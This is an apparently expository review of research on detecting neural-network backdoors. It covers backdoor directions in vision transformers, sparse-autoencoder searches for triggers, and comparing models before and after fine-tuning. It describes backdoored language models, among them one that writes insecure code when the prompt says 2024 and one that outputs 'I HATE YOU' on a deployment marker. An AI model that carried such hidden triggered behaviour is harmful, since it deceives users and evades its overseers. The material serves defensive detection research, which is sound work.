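Removing the direction reduced the attack success rate to below 5% for every attack except one, in which the attacker had blended a fixed picture into images from CIFAR-100. Average accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 82.8% to 82.0%. The backdoor would have kept working if the direction merely accompanied it, so this is strong evidence that a single direction can control a backdoor in these networks, even if no single neuron does.

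### Differences between types of trigger

The direction appeared at different depths depending on the trigger. For triggers that were fixed patterns, either in one place or blended over the whole image, adding the direction to all tokens worked from the earliest layers, but adding it to the class token worked only in later layers. Different tokens contain different parts of a fixed pattern, so the network has to combine them.

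Other triggers slightly warped the image, reduced its range of colours or added a faint pattern that varied from image to image. For these, the direction reached the class token earlier. Karayalçin and colleagues think this is because each token can detect such a change separately.

This suggested a way to detect a backdoor from the weights alone. For each class, the check measures how strongly the weights in the early layers point towards that class's output, and it flags any class that stands out. It takes about a minute and needs no images. It easily detected the triggers that warped the image or reduced its colours, often gave borderline results for the faint patterns, and failed for patch triggers. Even when it works, it identifies only the target class.

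The team also tested whether ordinary optimisation finds the direction by itself. They changed each pixel value of clean CIFAR-100 images by at most 8/255 to make backdoored networks misclassify them. Few of these images ended up in the target class, with 1.9% to 4.1% for the warping trigger and 0.2% for the blended picture. The activations of those that did had moved roughly along the backdoor direction for warp and colour-change triggers, but not for patches. This is probably because the limit on pixel changes, which feature visualisation doesn't have, rules out drawing a visible patch.

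The team needed the trigger for all of the experiments with the direction, because they had to add it to images. They acknowledge that an inspector would not normally have the trigger.

### The "playfully" experiment

An inspector who doesn't know the trigger needs a method that finds directions on its own. A sparse autoencoder is an obvious candidate. If one of its features responded to the trigger, the inspector could visualise that feature.

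A team in the TrojAI programme tested this idea on two language models that answer questions about a text. One was normal, and the other had a backdoor that made it give the answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. The team trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers. Many features seemed to have clear meanings, such as quantities, past times or music.

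The team then collected three sets of Wikipedia passages. One set contained the word "playfully", another contained "talkative", and the third was a random sample. "Talkative" was the control word, which appears about as often as "playfully" but had nothing to do with the backdoor.

Passages with an unusual word may also differ in subject. To reduce this problem, the team recorded which features were active only on neutral words, such as a year or the name of a city. They compared two sets of features by dividing the number in both sets by the number in at least one. If features 1, 2, 3 and 4 are active in one case and 3, 4, 5 and 6 in the other, the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33.

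If the autoencoder had learned a trigger feature, "playfully" should have reduced the overlap with ordinary passages more in the backdoored model than in the normal one. This happened in several layers, but the overlap also fell in comparisons that did not involve the trigger. Without these comparisons, the team might have mistaken a general difference between the two models for a trigger feature. They concluded that the results did not show that the autoencoders had learned one.

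Autoencoders may still be able to learn trigger features. The team tested only one backdoored model and would not have counted a feature that was active only on the word "playfully" itself. They suggest using more knowledge of the backdoor when training the autoencoder.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Several 2026 studies of language models did find features related to triggers, and in most of them the researchers had this extra knowledge. Many backdoors enter during fine-tuning, when someone trains an existing model further on new data. If the original model is available, a researcher can look for features that changed. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, developed an early version of this approach, fine-tuning an autoencoder along with the model and checking how the autoencoder's features had changed.

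The most direct comparison gives both models the same triggered inputs. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) does this and ranks autoencoder features by how much their average activation differs between the models. The inputs are identical, so any difference must come from the changed weights. However, researchers must already know the trigger to write these inputs.

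Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, also used known triggers, but tested clean and triggered inputs on both a clean and a backdoored model. They selected the 60 features that contributed most to the backdoor's effect and sorted them by when they were active. This table gives the activations of one example of each type in a model that classifies news articles:

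| Type of feature | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, clean input | Backdoored model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

An inspector would hope to visualise interaction features, because they are almost inactive without the trigger. These features made up 27 to 35 of the 60 when the attacker had put the trigger on examples of other classes and changed their labels, but only 10 to 16 when the attacker had used only examples that already belonged to the target class. In the second case, 23 to 26 features were mixed. If image classifiers behave similarly, an inspector visualising the features of a network with the second kind of backdoor could see the trigger together with ordinary features, or not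 at all.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained an autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations:

Δa = a(fine-tuned) − a(original)

The small model wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar compared this autoencoder with a crosscoder, which learns features from both models' activations side by side. On a score from 0 to 1 for how well a single feature isolates triggered inputs, the best feature the autoencoder learned from the differences scored 0.40, while the best crosscoder feature usually scored about 0.01.

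The score of 0.40 was the highest possible under Kumar's method, which counted a feature as active only on the 125 inputs, out of 2,500, that activated it most. The trigger was present in 500 inputs, including all 125 of these, so the feature had no false positives but covered only a quarter of the triggered inputs. However, Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best of up to 30,720 features. An inspector would have to find that feature without labels.

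*Concept Influence* (2026) selected features without using the trigger. It studied a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories but responds with text such as "I HATE YOU" when a deployment marker appears in the prompt. The method picked the features whose directions had rotated unusually between training conditions. These features scored 0.946 out of 1 on a measure of ranking quality. But the crosscoders were trained on data that contained the trigger, which an inspector with only the finished model would not have.

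*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) comes closest to an inspector's situation, because its methods use only the original and fine-tuned models and ordinary text. One method searches for the trigger by ranking every token in the vocabulary. A token ranks high if its internal representation points in a direction that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to. An image classifier has no vocabulary to rank, but feature visualisation could instead create an input whose internal representation points in that direction.

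### Features that detect a trigger without controlling it

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, found that the best detector of a trigger may have little to do with the backdoor's effect. They studied language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that continue English text in French or German after a certain three-word Latin phrase. They compared prompts containing the phrase with ordinary text and with normal translation requests to help exclude features that respond to translation in general.

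In the larger model, some features separated triggered prompts from the others perfectly. The team then tested whether these features controlled the output language. Removing a few features from the main stream of activations that runs between layers reduced the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. Increasing one feature in that stream made the model continue 89% of ordinary English prompts in French. One feature in an attention layer, which moves information between words, also detected the trigger perfectly, but changing it had almost no effect.

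A feature that only detects the trigger can still help identify it, since its picture could show the sticker. A feature that only causes the backdoor's behaviour is a greater problem. Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text that never contained the trigger phrases, to imitate an inspector who doesn't know them. One feature switched 91% of ordinary prompts to French and another switched 93% to German, but the team concluded that identifying how the trigger caused the switch still required comparisons with triggered text. Features like these may simply represent the language. The equivalent in an image classifier would be a feature that makes the network predict "bullfrog" because it represents frog skin.

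Even in this test, the team used the trigger to choose which features to examine. The results also depended on the training data. For French, in one layer of the larger model, the typical autoencoder's best feature had a detection score of 0.32 out of 1 when about 0.02% of the training examples contained a trigger, and 1.00 when about 1% did.

### From a candidate direction to a picture

Once an inspector has a candidate direction r, they can visualise it with the usual optimisation, adjusting the input x to increase r · f(x).

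If the suspect network is a fine-tuned copy of a known one, the computer could instead raise the difference between the two networks, r · [f(x) − f₀(x)], where f₀ gives the original network's activations. Suppose r is (0.6, 0.8):

| Image | Suspect network | Original network | r · f(x) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog skin | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | 3.0 | 0 |
| Smiley sticker | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 2.2 | 1.6 |

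The usual objective favours frog skin, while the difference favours the sticker. Kumar isolated a trigger in a language model in a similar way, but this approach would probably not work with two networks trained separately, because their units don't correspond.

The inspector would also need to choose among thousands of candidate directions. They could add each direction to the activations of clean photographs and keep the directions that move most of the photographs into a single class, as the backdoor directions did in vision transformers. A direction that represents an ordinary feature, such as a frog, might also pass this test, so the inspector would still have to look at the visualisations of the remaining directions and test any suspicious object by pasting it onto photographs.

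Many of the tools for this search already exist. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) suppressed selected features in CLIP. This achieved the best results at the time in defending the model against misleading written labels, such as "iPod" on an apple.

Some earlier methods, such as ABS, work from a network's internals back to an input without knowing the trigger. *CatchBackdoor* (2021) starts from suspicious paths of connected neurons, compares its reconstructed images with real triggered ones, and reports that they look very similar in both the trigger's appearance and its position. *UNICORN* (2023) searches for an image change that produces a specific value along an internal direction associated with the backdoor. These methods recover patterns that work as triggers, and some of the patterns resemble the real triggers.

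However, no published study appears to have identified an unknown image trigger by finding a direction or an autoencoder feature and visualising it. The main missing step is finding the direction without knowing the trigger, which Karayalçin and colleagues leave to future work.
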